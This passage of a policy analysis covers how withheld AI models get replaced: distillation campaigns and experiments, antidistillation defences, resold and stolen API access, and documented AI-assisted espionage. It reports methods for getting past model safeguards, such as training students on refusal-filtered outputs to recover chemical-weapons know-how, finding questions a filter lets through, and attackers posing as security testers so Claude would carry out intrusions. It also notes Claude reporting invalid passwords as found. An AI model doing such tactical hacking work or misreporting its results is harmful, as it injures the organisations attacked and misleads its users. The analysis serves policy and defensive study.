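No independent body has checked the counts. SCSP calls them "provider-reported allegations" and points out that they cover different periods. Its total for the February and June disclosures is 44.8 million exchanges, but the figures by company add up to 45.35 million. The difference seems to be harmless rounding, since Anthropic's February headline was "over 16 million" and its figures for the three companies add up to 16.55 million.

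Attribution is the weaker point, because outsiders can't inspect the technical data Anthropic used to identify each company. Anthropic also competes with the accused companies, and in February it used its findings to argue for export controls it has long supported. But OpenAI and three government agencies describe the same kind of activity, and Anthropic says industry partners saw some of the same actors on their own platforms. Large campaigns probably took place, but the exact numbers are much less reliable.

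How much the student models gained is even less certain. Klein called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" but said that Anthropic could not quantify them precisely. SCSP warns that "Convergence does not establish causation", because benchmark scores can't separate what Chinese engineers achieved themselves from what their models learned from American ones. SCSP's own chart uses an Epoch AI index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. On that index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when R1 appeared. By November 2025 it had grown again to about 9, although several of the alleged campaigns were under way that year. The gap might have grown even more without them, but the volume of distillation is evidently a poor guide to how far behind the Chinese models are.

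The Chinese government rejects the accusations. When the White House made similar ones in an April memo, the Chinese embassy called them "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In September, Beijing threatened countermeasures if Washington used the allegations to "contain" Chinese AI, Tom's Hardware reports. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. The agencies say Moonshot used Fable 5 for its Kimi K3 model. Moonshot denied that distillation was behind the model's gains and credited changes to its architecture, according to *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* (Lin, 2026).

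Distillation is a standard technique, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. It objects to the lack of permission and the false accounts. Critics reply that American developers trained on other people's books and web pages without asking, and CyberScoop notes that they face lawsuits over it. American companies have apparently learned from Chinese models too. Tom's Hardware cites a South China Morning Post claim that Thinking Machines, an American developer, generated early training data with several models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, so this would not have required false accounts. These arguments matter for deciding what the companies deserve, but permission doesn't affect how soon a student model becomes available.

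### Countermeasures and their first effects

At first, American law provided few ways to act against the distillation campaigns. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June that existing export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. The April memo mainly promised cooperation. According to ASIS International, the White House planned to share information about foreign campaigns with American developers and help them coordinate. An article in Just Security called for sanctions and use of the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, arguing that technical defences had proved insufficient. Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had added none of the Chinese model developers to that list over distillation.

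The Commerce Department then restricted computing power instead. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, advanced chips in data centres anywhere in the world need a licence if they provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Some operators who already provide it have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, Lin reports. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the same rule formally abolished an earlier export control on model weights, which the government had already said it would not enforce.

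The first report that the defences were slowing anyone down came a week later. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November. A person familiar with the matter said in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation had helped delay the release, and that the new chip rule could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

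This fits an argument that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, made in the April memo. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he expected the abilities of distilled models might not hold up as detection improved. But the evidence is thin, because the sources are anonymous and only one links the delay of GLM-5.5 to distillation. Z.ai also released GLM-5.4 the same week. It is built on an existing model about a quarter the size of the planned flagship, and Z.ai says it performs as well as models three or four times as large.

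Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin that measures against distillation should mostly affect refinements of existing models, and so the smaller releases between flagships, while a chip shortage should affect the flagships. So far Z.ai has managed the smaller release but is late with the flagship. This suggests that chips or ordinary engineering problems may explain more of the delay than the measures against distillation do, though the chip rule took effect too late to have caused the initial delay.

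A delay at Z.ai or Moonshot would also delay the criminal groups that wait to download their models. Beijing could lengthen that delay through export controls. On 16 October the Chinese government proposed adding 40 technologies, some of them in AI, to its export control list, and it required exporters to register in the meantime. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), it is unclear what counts as exporting a model. If the final rules cover the publication of weights, Chinese agencies could have a capable model before ransomware groups abroad can download it.

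## What experiments show a model can learn from another's outputs

The number of exchanges in a campaign measures how much a distiller collected, not how much its model learned. Researchers can measure the learning by training a student model themselves, testing it before and after, and changing one thing at a time. Their experiments are also relevant to Anthropic's worry that distillers can gain some of Mythos Preview's abilities from related models sold to the public.

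### The share of ability recovered

A common measure is the share of the gap between student and teacher that the training closed:

share recovered = (student after − student before) / (teacher − student before)

In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small Alibaba model, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Its score rose from 4.0% to 44.6%, and this copy became the teacher. They then trained a second copy of the original model on 2,000 of the teacher's worked solutions, and it scored 43.0%. The student therefore gained 39.0 points to the teacher's 40.6, or 96% of the teacher's improvement. This is close to the best case for distillation, because student and teacher began as the same model and the skill was narrow.

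The formula attributes everything the student gained during training to the teacher. In the same experiment, a copy trained only on Wikipedia text, without the teacher, rose to 7.4%, which counts as 8% recovered. A result is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison student that got the same amount of training but no teacher.

Recovering a high share of the gap also doesn't prove that the student learned something new. In *D-Skill*, Yuan, Li and Gonzalez (2026) improved students' scores without changing any weights. They had a model compare how a teacher and a student handled the same 99 spreadsheet tasks and write down the lessons, then gave the student this text as instructions. One student, the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, rose from 28.0% to 71.7% on new tasks. The teacher scored 79.3%, so the advice alone recovered 85% of the gap. The researchers had given the teacher its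 own instruction document to widen the gap, but kept that document's text out of the comparison. The student could evidently do most of this work already and only needed to know how to approach it. In such a case, a substitute for the withheld model almost exists before any distillation begins, as with the older models that better software turns into capable bug finders.

### Copying style and copying ability

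Early results suggested that distillation was a poor way to build a substitute. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that student models copied their teachers' style more than their ability. The later experiments described here mostly use tasks with checkable answers, where a convincing tone doesn't improve the score, and several give the student the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers.

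A model can learn much more from another model's reasoning than from its final answers alone. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, on the outputs of GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Before this training, it solved 0.76% of the GSM8K math problems. Training on questions and final answers raised this to 3.43%, while training on the commercial models' reasoning raised it to between 52% and 55%.

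Including the reasoning helped far less on MATH, a set of much harder competition problems. The student's score rose from 1% to 11.25% with questions and answers only, and to between 12% and 16% with the reasoning. Gemini's reasoning added less than one point, which may be due to chance.

These results probably depend more on the student than on its teachers. Before training, the student scored below 1% on grade-school problems, which suggests that it hardly ever produced an answer in the expected form, so part of the gain may come from learning to write out steps and state a result. The student did about as well with a much smaller teacher, a 7-billion-parameter open-weight model that DeepSeek made by training a Qwen model on R1's solutions. With that teacher it reached about 57% on GSM8K and 15% on MATH, closing 65% and 23% of the gap. A 3-billion-parameter student seems to reach its limits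 long before it has learned everything a leading commercial model could teach it.

Nie and colleagues tested how much of the teacher's output a student needs. A language model assigns a score to every possible next token, and some APIs report the scores of the most likely few. The researchers first gave the student scores only for the text of the mathematics questions, not for any solutions. The student recovered 12% of the gap with the scores of the most likely tokens, and 57% with the scores of all tokens. With complete worked solutions, it recovered 96%. The student can't learn from scores for the question text how the teacher gets from one step to the next, which seems to be most of the skill in mathematics.

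Code transferred more easily. On short programming exercises, students closed about the same share of the gap with the teacher whether they learned from the scores of the likeliest tokens (46%) or from all scores (44%). When trained on complete programs, they matched the teacher. Hiding the scores therefore makes little difference to a distiller who can still read full answers.

### Imitation and practice with feedback

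A student model that learns by imitation sees only the situations its teacher encountered. In a task with many steps, it will eventually make a mistake the teacher would not have made, leaving it with no example to follow. The next mistake takes it further from its training examples. This matters little for a short word problem but a lot for a task that takes hundreds of commands.

Practice with feedback, as in R1's reinforcement learning, avoids this problem because the student trains on its own attempts, including its mistakes. But a student that never succeeds learns nothing from practice, and the feedback often shows only whether an attempt worked, not what would have been better. A teacher can help the student complete tasks it would otherwise fail and can explain what to do.

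In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) combined practice with advice from a stronger model. Their student, Qwen3.5-4B, practised long tasks such as programming and web design. While working, it could ask DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash questions, but it saw only the written replies. The method kept the successful attempts in which the student took advice. When the student later tried the same task alone, a second copy of the student scored every word with the successful attempt in view. In the final test, on 640 tasks, no student had access to the adviser.

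| Training of the 4-billion-parameter student | Score | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.3 | 0% |
| Imitation of the teacher's continuations of the student's attempts | 47.2 | 5% |
| Practice with advice, but no step to retain it | 47.5 | 6% |
| Practice without an adviser | 54.2 | 25% |
| Practice with advice, plus imitation of successful advised attempts | 55.4 | 29% |
| Full method | 59.8 | 41% |
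| Teacher | 80.7 | 100% |

The students that scored 59.8 and 55.4 differed only in the last step of training. Both first practised with the same rewards and the same adviser. The student that scored 55.4 then copied the successful attempts, while the other had its own new attempts judged against them. Because the copying student had also practised with rewards, its score doesn't measure imitation alone. The student that trained on the teacher's continuations is closer to a test of pure imitation, and it barely improved.

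Most of the gain came from practice, since a student without an adviser recovered 25% of the gap. The adviser added 5.6 points to that. With 640 test tasks, chance alone can shift each score by about two points, so the ranking of the 54.2 and 55.4 scores is uncertain. The full method's lead is more certain.

A student model can also become dependent on advice. The student that practised with advice but had no step to retain it scored 62.4 with advice and 47.5 without it. A distiller who loses access to the teacher halfway through may therefore be left with very little, so even late account bans have some value.

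Of the five kinds of task in the test, programming is the closest to building exploits. On programming tasks, the full method raised the student's score from 27.3 to 36.7, closing only 19% of the gap to the teacher's 78.1. Some of the gain carried over to two outside tests of command-line work and software repair, where the student improved by about five points each.

### Whether refusals keep a dangerous ability from a student

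A developer can sell access to a model and still withhold some of its abilities by training it to refuse dangerous requests and filtering its outputs. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) tested whether these safeguards also prevent another model from gaining those abilities by training on the outputs. They collected only harmless answers from a Claude model, about chemistry close to that of chemical weapons. They then took open-weight models whose refusals had been removed, trained them on these answers, and graded them on eight tasks about chemical weapons.

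The students closed 25% to 39% of the gap with Claude 3.5 Sonnet without its safeguards. Llama 3.3 70B gained the most, and the smallest student, with 8 billion parameters, gained the least. Training on textbooks or on the student's own answers helped little or made the student worse, so most of the gain must have come from the stronger model's answers.

The researchers also checked whether the students had merely learned to sound like Claude. They trained other students on Claude's answers about more distant sciences, which had a similar length and format. These students recovered only 7% to 17% of the gap, compared with 34% for a student trained on answers from the closest field, so style alone can't explain the result. Style can still distort a careless measurement. When the researchers counted technical keywords instead of comparing procedures, the share of the gap that Llama 3.3 70B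 recovered rose from 39% to 62%. The keyword score fell for only a tenth of the errors that the researchers had planted.

To find out how much refusals helped, the researchers trained another student on harmful answers that the safeguards would normally have blocked. It recovered 51%, compared with 34% from harmless answers alone, so refusals reduced the transfer by about a third. Using a newer teacher more than made up for that reduction. Harmless answers from Claude 4 Opus brought the same Llama model 71% of the way to the level of the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An ability that a developer withholds in one model may therefore become easier to reach each time anyone releases a better model, even if every release refuses dangerous requests.

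Anthropic's experimental filter system at first blocked nearly all of the study's harmless chemistry questions, but the researchers found other harmless questions that it let through. A student model trained on the answers recovered 49% of the gap, about as much as one whose teacher had no such filter.

The study has considerable limits. A language model graded the procedures, and nobody tested them in a laboratory. The grader agreed with human experts' preferences in 88% of cases, but it lowered the score for only half of the planted errors. A single mistake can ruin a chemical procedure, so closing 39% of the gap on this scale does not mean gaining 39% of the ability to make a weapon. The student models also remained clearly worse than the unrestricted teacher.

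It is unclear whether the same holds for hacking. A student model has no quick way to practise chemistry, but software can check at once whether an exploit works. Someone distilling a model for cyber abilities could therefore follow imitation with practice, and might recover more than these chemistry students did. But building an exploit takes many steps, which makes imitation alone less useful.

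Most of the experiments used only 5,000 questions, about as many as Alibaba's operators sent every 11 minutes in the campaign that Anthropic reported in June. So few questions would hardly stand out, and such a project seems within reach of a criminal group with one competent machine-learning engineer and rented machines. Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest that developers could vet customers before giving them access to some scientific abilities, which would withhold part of a generally available model.

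### What technical defences achieve and what they cost

OpenAI and Anthropic lose little by showing summaries instead of their models' raw reasoning, but users can't check the models' steps.

Showing only summaries of a model's reasoning appears to give modest protection, at least for easy tasks. The commercial outputs in the experiment, which Allouah and colleagues describe as summaries, still brought the student to between 52% and 55% on GSM8K. The small open-weight teacher, which showed its full reasoning, brought it to 57%. The teachers differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of summarizing. A distiller may also be able to recover some of what a summary leaves out. Allouah and colleagues cite another group that trained a model to reconstruct detailed reasoning from summaries and answers.

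A second defence alters the answers themselves. In *antidistillation sampling*, the teacher favours plausible words that would make poor training data, based on estimates from a small model standing in for the student. Allouah and colleagues compared it with their own method, which needs less computation and mixes the teacher's word choices with those of a weaker model. They tested both against an ordinary student, which weights all collected answers equally, and a selective one, which gives more weight to the answers that help it most.

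| Test and defence | Teacher's score | Ordinary student | Selective student | Time to generate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| GSM8K, mixing | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |
| MATH, none | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1× |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.9× |
| MATH, mixing | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.3× |

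On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowers the ordinary student's score by 23 points and the teacher's by 5. With the selective student, both lose about 5 points, so the defence harms honest users about as much as the distiller. It also nearly triples the time the teacher needs for an answer. The result with the selective student probably still overstates how well the defence works, because that student sent no additional requests and didn't rewrite any answers.

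The altered reasoning is also harder to follow. An AI judge rated whether a reader could identify and check each step, and it gave high marks to fewer answers produced with antidistillation sampling than with the mixing method. Some of the altered answers contain long stretches of one repeated word, which a distiller can easily spot.

Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, found that deleting such repetitions before training was enough to raise the student's score significantly. At the strongest settings they consider practical, antidistillation sampling cuts the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by about 20%, a loss few paying customers would accept. They argue that nobody can tell whether such a defence works without specifying how many requests the attacker can send, how many different questions it has and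 which functions the API offers. They also warn that an overrated defence could do more harm than no defence, because policymakers may rely on it.

Developers could limit this drawback by altering answers only for suspected distillers, as the American agencies advise. Filters also have a drawback, since they can block legitimate questions. Kaunismaa and colleagues report that the experimental system that failed to stop their transfer also refused about 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, an academic science test.

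These results suggest that technical defences make distillation somewhat less efficient and delay a distiller who doesn't adapt. None of the experiments measured the delay in weeks or months, so they don't show how much the defences lengthen substitution time. A distiller who loses a fifth of the benefit might make up for it in a few days by asking more questions, or might never reach the threshold they need.

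### From small students to frontier models

The student models in these experiments had between 0.6 and 72 billion parameters, and most had fewer than 10 billion. Their training sets contained a few thousand examples. The companies accused of distilling Claude train much larger models. They may have collected millions of answers, which they combine with their own data and reinforcement learning. It is hard to predict whether they recover a larger or smaller share than the small student models did.

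More data helps only up to a point. In *ReAD*, Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the outputs of a 70-billion-parameter one, targeting one ability at a time. The abilities that improved most gained more when training went from 20 to 80 million tokens than when it went from 80 to 150 million. More training also did more damage to other abilities. In the chemistry experiments, some tasks kept improving up to 10,000 examples, while others stopped improving at 500. A company with 28.8 million exchanges can avoid part of this by spreading them over many abilities, but it can't expect the benefit to grow in proportion to the number of exchanges.

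The effect of the student's size is less clear. In the chemistry study, a 70-billion-parameter student gained the most. In the adviser experiment, a 9-billion-parameter student finished at 61.3, slightly above the smaller student. But it had started at 54.2, so it recovered only 27% of its gap, compared with 41% for the smaller student. A nearly frontier-level student has even less left to gain, and what remains is presumably the hardest part, where the MATH results suggest that imitation helps least. However, a strong student can follow reasoning that a 3-billion-parameter model cannot, and it succeeds often enough in practice to learn from feedback.

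Laboratory experiments also do not measure some of the benefits the campaigns gained. Z.ai used Claude to clean up existing material, and DeepSeek used it to grade answers. This saves engineers' time but may not show up as a copied ability. Such help could shorten a substitution time even if the share recovered were small.

Kimi K3 may be a full-scale test, since the American agencies say Moonshot built it with the help of Claude Fable 5. But outsiders can't apply the formula, because it requires the student's score without the teacher and they have no version of Kimi K3 trained without Claude's answers.

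## Resold and stolen access to restricted models

Someone who buys or steals access to a restricted model can use the full model as soon as the account works, whereas distillation requires training a student model, which in most experiments still fell short of its teacher. When a model has many customers, buying or stealing access is probably the fastest way to replace it, because any customer's account could be resold or stolen.

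But the developer can still log, limit and cut off resold or stolen access, and its safeguards still apply, though they sometimes block legitimate users. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable blocked some of Hugging Face's investigation, and the company turned to open-weight models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Attackers can also switch to open-weight models when safeguards block them.

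How much a ban achieves depends on how quickly the user can replace the account:

share of time with access = account lifetime / (account lifetime + time to replace it)

If an account lasts a week and a new one takes twelve hours to arrange, the user has access 93% of the time. If the developer closes accounts after one day, the user still has access 67% of the time. Closing an account matters much more for a withheld model with few approved customers, because finding another account could take months.

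### Transfer stations

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) notes that Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China and that OpenAI may suspend customers who use or resell its API from unsupported countries. Chinese developers get around these restrictions with resellers they call transfer stations. A transfer station is a server outside China that passes a customer's requests to the American developer through the station's own accounts and returns the answers. In *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, Qian (2026) found such services advertised openly and ranked by price and reliability. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* reports that other sellers offer whole Claude accounts on the shopping site Taobao and on Telegram.

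Transfer stations usually charge 1 yuan (about $0.14) for tokens that would cost $1 from Anthropic, a discount of about 86%. Part of the discount comes from free trial credits, leftover quotas and $200 monthly subscriptions that several customers share. Some accounts are paid for with stolen credit cards, though nobody knows how many. Chinese developers also allege that operators make their real profit by selling records of customers' conversations for distillation and other uses, but Qian describes systematic sales as unverified.

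Some operators save money by substituting models, so a customer who pays for Claude Opus may get answers from a cheaper Claude model or a Chinese one. *Real Money, Fake Models* audited 17 resellers, Qian reports, and found that a model sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, while the genuine one scored 84%. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, GTG-50021, that sold a different model as Claude. The group also used its software to steal customers' Anthropic logins, which it sold to other resellers. Buyers can therefore get access quickly, but those who need a particular ability have to check which model they received.

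Most customers seem to want only a good model at a low price. Qian mentions professors, students, programmers and hobbyists. *Real Money, Fake Models* adds that official prices can be too high for individual researchers, and that many papers at the major AI conferences come from countries without official access. A reseller's existence therefore doesn't show that its customers distil models or attack anyone. The NSA, CISA and FBI accuse Chinese AI companies of using transfer stations for distillation, which may well be true of a few large customers. Qian objects that earlier American accusations treated the whole resale network as something those companies had designed for distillation.

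Nobody has published a reliable total for the market. One network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts, according to an Anthropic figure that Qian quotes. Anthropic also studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. The two figures measure different things, and the 832 may not include every malicious account, but they suggest that attackers make up a small part of the illicit traffic.

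Anthropic's restrictions have made access harder to get but have not stopped resale. In September 2025 it excluded companies that are more than half Chinese-owned, wherever they operate. In April 2026 it began asking some users for a government identity document and a live selfie. Resellers can pay people in poorer countries to pass these checks, and Qian writes that resellers can set up a replacement within hours of a ban.

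The American developer still sees and filters requests sent through a transfer station, so Qian goes too far in concluding that the station's operator, and not the developer, controls the model's operation for these users. But the developer no longer knows who the customer is, and it can easily miss a harmful project whose individual requests look innocent and come from several accounts.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

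In the best-known state case, Anthropic noticed in mid-September 2025 that a group was using the company's programming tool, Claude Code, to break into computer systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group had about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

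The operators had built software that divided an attack into small technical jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude. Claude mapped networks, found flaws, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted the data by intelligence value. Humans picked the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from scouting to attack and choosing which data to take.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example from its report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the human spent 2 to 10 minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours on a database, and the human spent 5 to 20 minutes. The human's time in these examples is roughly 3% to 6% of Claude's, well below the 10% to 20% that Anthropic gives for the whole campaign. The larger figure may include work such as choosing targets, but Anthropic doesn't explain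 how it compared human effort with Claude's.

Claude's safeguards did not stop the group, whose operators claimed to be testing their clients' security. But the operators had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery.

Anthropic took ten days to map the campaign after noticing it, and banned accounts as it found them. It gives no starting date, so the time to detection is unknown. It also doesn't say which version of Claude the group used or how the group got its accounts.

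Anthropic's account is hard to test. It published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as network addresses, that help other security teams recognise the same attackers. Outsiders therefore can't confirm the link to the Chinese state or the share of work that Claude did. Anthropic's September 2026 report does give indicators for several cases. The campaign's novelty is also debatable. Anthropic calls it the first documented cyberattack that ran largely without human intervention at scale, but humans approved each escalation, the tools were mostly ordinary open-source ones, and the attackers apparently failed to breach most of their targets. A sceptic could fairly describe it as faster automation of familiar methods.

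If the attribution is right, a state-backed group chose Claude, an American model that Anthropic doesn't sell in China, when it could have downloaded DeepSeek's models for free. The group evidently thought Claude was worth the risk of detection.

### Which models state groups use

A year later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reported that both state-backed and criminal groups still relied on commercially available models. UNC5673, a Chinese group, used software that pools accounts from three American services, Gemini, Claude and OpenAI. If one developer bans the group, it can keep using the other two. APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and test exploits for them.

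Anthropic described two more espionage operations in September 2026. GTG-20006, which it links to the Russian group Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. When a security product detected the group's malware, the group's AI agents altered and rebuilt it until the product stopped detecting it. GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking team that included two undergraduates, targeted about 50 organisations. The team collected material that matched Beijing's intelligence priorities, but Anthropic doesn't say that it worked for the Chinese government.

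GTG-10007 is the more relevant to withheld models, because it used models on general sale for some of the kinds of work that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. One of its automated processes found more than a dozen possible new flaws in network devices within a month, and the team built working exploits for several families of such devices. Across all its cyber cases, Anthropic found malicious use of Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, but none of Fable or Mythos. A state-linked group that needs a few working exploits, rather than the best available exploit builder, may have been able to replace a withheld model almost immediately, though Anthropic doesn't date the exploits precisely enough to confirm that.

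State users also run open-weight models themselves, though the evidence is thinner. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025 this user asked for help planning a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a report on the campaign's progress. The refusal therefore delayed the operation by about two weeks at most.

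It is unclear what replaced ChatGPT. OpenAI couldn't confirm the user's claim that teams in their province had tried DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on their own machines. The same province supposedly had 300 people working on such operations, and they could have written the plan without AI. The result was also poor, and no YouTube video that OpenAI found had more than a handful of views.

Other users combine the two kinds of model. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to prepare phishing software that would run on DeepSeek. More recently, John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, said that state-linked groups break into companies' cloud servers and install their own models there. One was a Chinese espionage group that had previously attacked the United States, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026),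 a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times story.

These reports can't show which models state groups prefer. Anthropic and OpenAI can see how people use Claude and ChatGPT, respectively, but nobody outside an intelligence service sees what it does with a model on its own computers, so the most cautious groups are probably missing from the reports.

### Stolen accounts and keys

Criminals can use the same commercial models at a paying customer's expense if they have that customer's API key, a string of characters that identifies the account. Microsoft filed an early lawsuit over this kind of abuse in December 2024. It accused a network it calls Storm-2139 of using customers' stolen keys to reach OpenAI's image models on Microsoft's cloud and selling that access to others. Microsoft had noticed the abuse in July 2024.

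By 2026 there was an established market for resold and stolen access to restricted models. LB.ua reports that Google's investigators found access to Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's models at discounts of up to 97%, which would reduce a $200 monthly subscription to $6. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the developer closes the account, so the seller bears the cost of a ban instead of the criminal customer.

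Stolen keys to AI models can keep working for weeks. Members of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to publish it, took keys from companies they had broken into and used one for about three weeks to attack more victims. A French-speaking activist, GTG-50029, used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political organisations and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. In both cases, the requests looked to Anthropic as if they came from a legitimate customer, which makes a stolen key harder to detect than a newly registered account.

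Attackers also look for models that their owners have left open to the internet. The security company Symantec set up a decoy, which received more than 127,000 requests in the summer of 2026, mostly from people or programs checking what was there. One group sent the decoy its complete instructions for an AI agent to find new targets, steal databases and install cryptocurrency-mining software, in up to 100,000 steps without human approval. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reports that attackers also search for companies' own model servers. If attackers find an open-weight model there, they can use it without an account or suitable machines of their own, and no developer monitors what they do.

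### Have criminals moved to open-weight models?

Some criminal services claim to run their own AI models but use commercial ones. The toolkit Xanthorox was sold as a private, self-hosted AI for writing malware and ransomware. Google found that it ran on several commercial products, including Gemini, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*. Its customers unknowingly relied on access that Google could cut off.

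There is better evidence of a shift on criminal forums. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026) describes a study by the security company Bitsight of thousands of posts on 16 of these forums from February to August 2026. Mentions of open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek rose sharply, and forum members ranked models by how readily they comply. Some members removed the refusal training themselves. But ways to trick a model out of its refusals remained the most popular AI topic, and discussion of them grew by about three quarters.

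Forum posts show what criminals discuss, which may differ from what they use. Criminals who use an open-weight model may not run it themselves. One reseller on the forums offered GLM for $0.053 per million input tokens, while the official service charged $1.12. At such prices, a small group has little reason to rent machines to run the model, unless it worries about what the reseller can see.

CrowdStrike, another security company, inspected the AI systems of four attacker groups that had left them open on the web. According to NDTV's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Guardrails To Boost Cyberattacks, Says CrowdStrike*, the groups used both Claude and open-weight DeepSeek models in attacks between May and August 2026, almost always in older versions. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers explained that attackers, like other customers, don't pay for the best model when a cheaper one will do. The sample is small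 and biased towards careless groups. NDTV doesn't say whether the four groups ran DeepSeek on their own machines or through someone else's service.

Biasini's *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (2026), a study for the network company Cisco, examined logs from attackers' own computers and likewise found commercial tools, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Gemini. Overall, criminals seem to have adopted open-weight models alongside commercial ones rather than in place of them.

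None of this evidence shows when criminals first used a particular open-weight release. Bitsight's study ended in August, the month GLM-5.3 was announced, so the rise in mentions of GLM must mostly concern earlier versions. The preference for older models also makes the delay harder to interpret, because a group that starts using a year-old model in May could have had it a year earlier but may have had no use for it then.

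### What the dates show

| Case | Model and release | First known misuse | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-2139 | Image models on Microsoft's cloud; versions not established | July 2024 | Lawsuit in December 2024 |
| Extortion with Claude Code | Claude Code, February 2025 | June 2025 at the latest | Unknown, by August 2025 |
| GTG-1002 | Claude Code, February 2025; model version unknown | Mid-September 2025 at the latest | Within ten days of detection |
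| ChatGPT user linked to Chinese police | Version unknown | Mid-October 2025 (refused) | Ban by February 2026 |
| Xanthorox | Gemini and others; versions unknown | Unknown, by February 2026 | Unknown |
| GTG-20006, GTG-10007 and ShinyHunters | Claude; versions unknown | Unknown | Between December 2025 and August 2026 |
| GTG-50029 | Claude; version unknown | Spring 2026 | By August 2026 |
| CrowdStrike's four groups | Older Claude and DeepSeek versions | May 2026 at the latest | Unknown |

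The clearest interval is for Claude Code, which Anthropic released as a preview in February 2025. In June, Anthropic identified a criminal using the tool for large-scale data theft and extortion, and it made the case public in August. A criminal was therefore using Claude Code within about four months of its release, and GTG-1002 within seven. Both figures are upper limits because they run to when Anthropic noticed the misuse. They don't show that criminals are faster than states, since a state group may hide better or may have started earlier without being noticed.

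On 11 May 2026, about a month after the April announcement of Mythos Preview, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that several criminal groups had planned a mass attack with an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. Google was highly confident that an AI model had helped them find the flaw and build the exploit. It didn't think the model was Gemini, but couldn't identify it. So criminals already had a model that could help with one such exploit. However, the exploit only bypassed the second login step of an administration tool, and attackers still needed a valid password. This is much easier than the complete browser exploits that Mythos Preview can build.

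### Access to models that are not on sale

All the cases so far involve models with thousands or millions of customers, but criminals have also tried to reach withheld ones. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking group that used to steal data from hotel booking and payment companies, obtained keys to several developers' models by tricking an AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing them. It then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, with the stated goal of reaching a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic says the group tried more than a dozen ways to reach the model and failed each time.

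The keys worked, and the group used them for further attacks. But a stolen key works only for the models its owner may use, so a thief who wants a withheld model has to steal a key from one of the few organisations with access to it. Anthropic says other groups are also targeting vendors, outside evaluators and members of trusted access programmes. Outsiders have used Mythos Preview without permission, as a later section describes.

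The risk grows with the number of approved organisations. If each has the same independent chance p of leaking its access in a given month, the chance that at least one of n organisations does so is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

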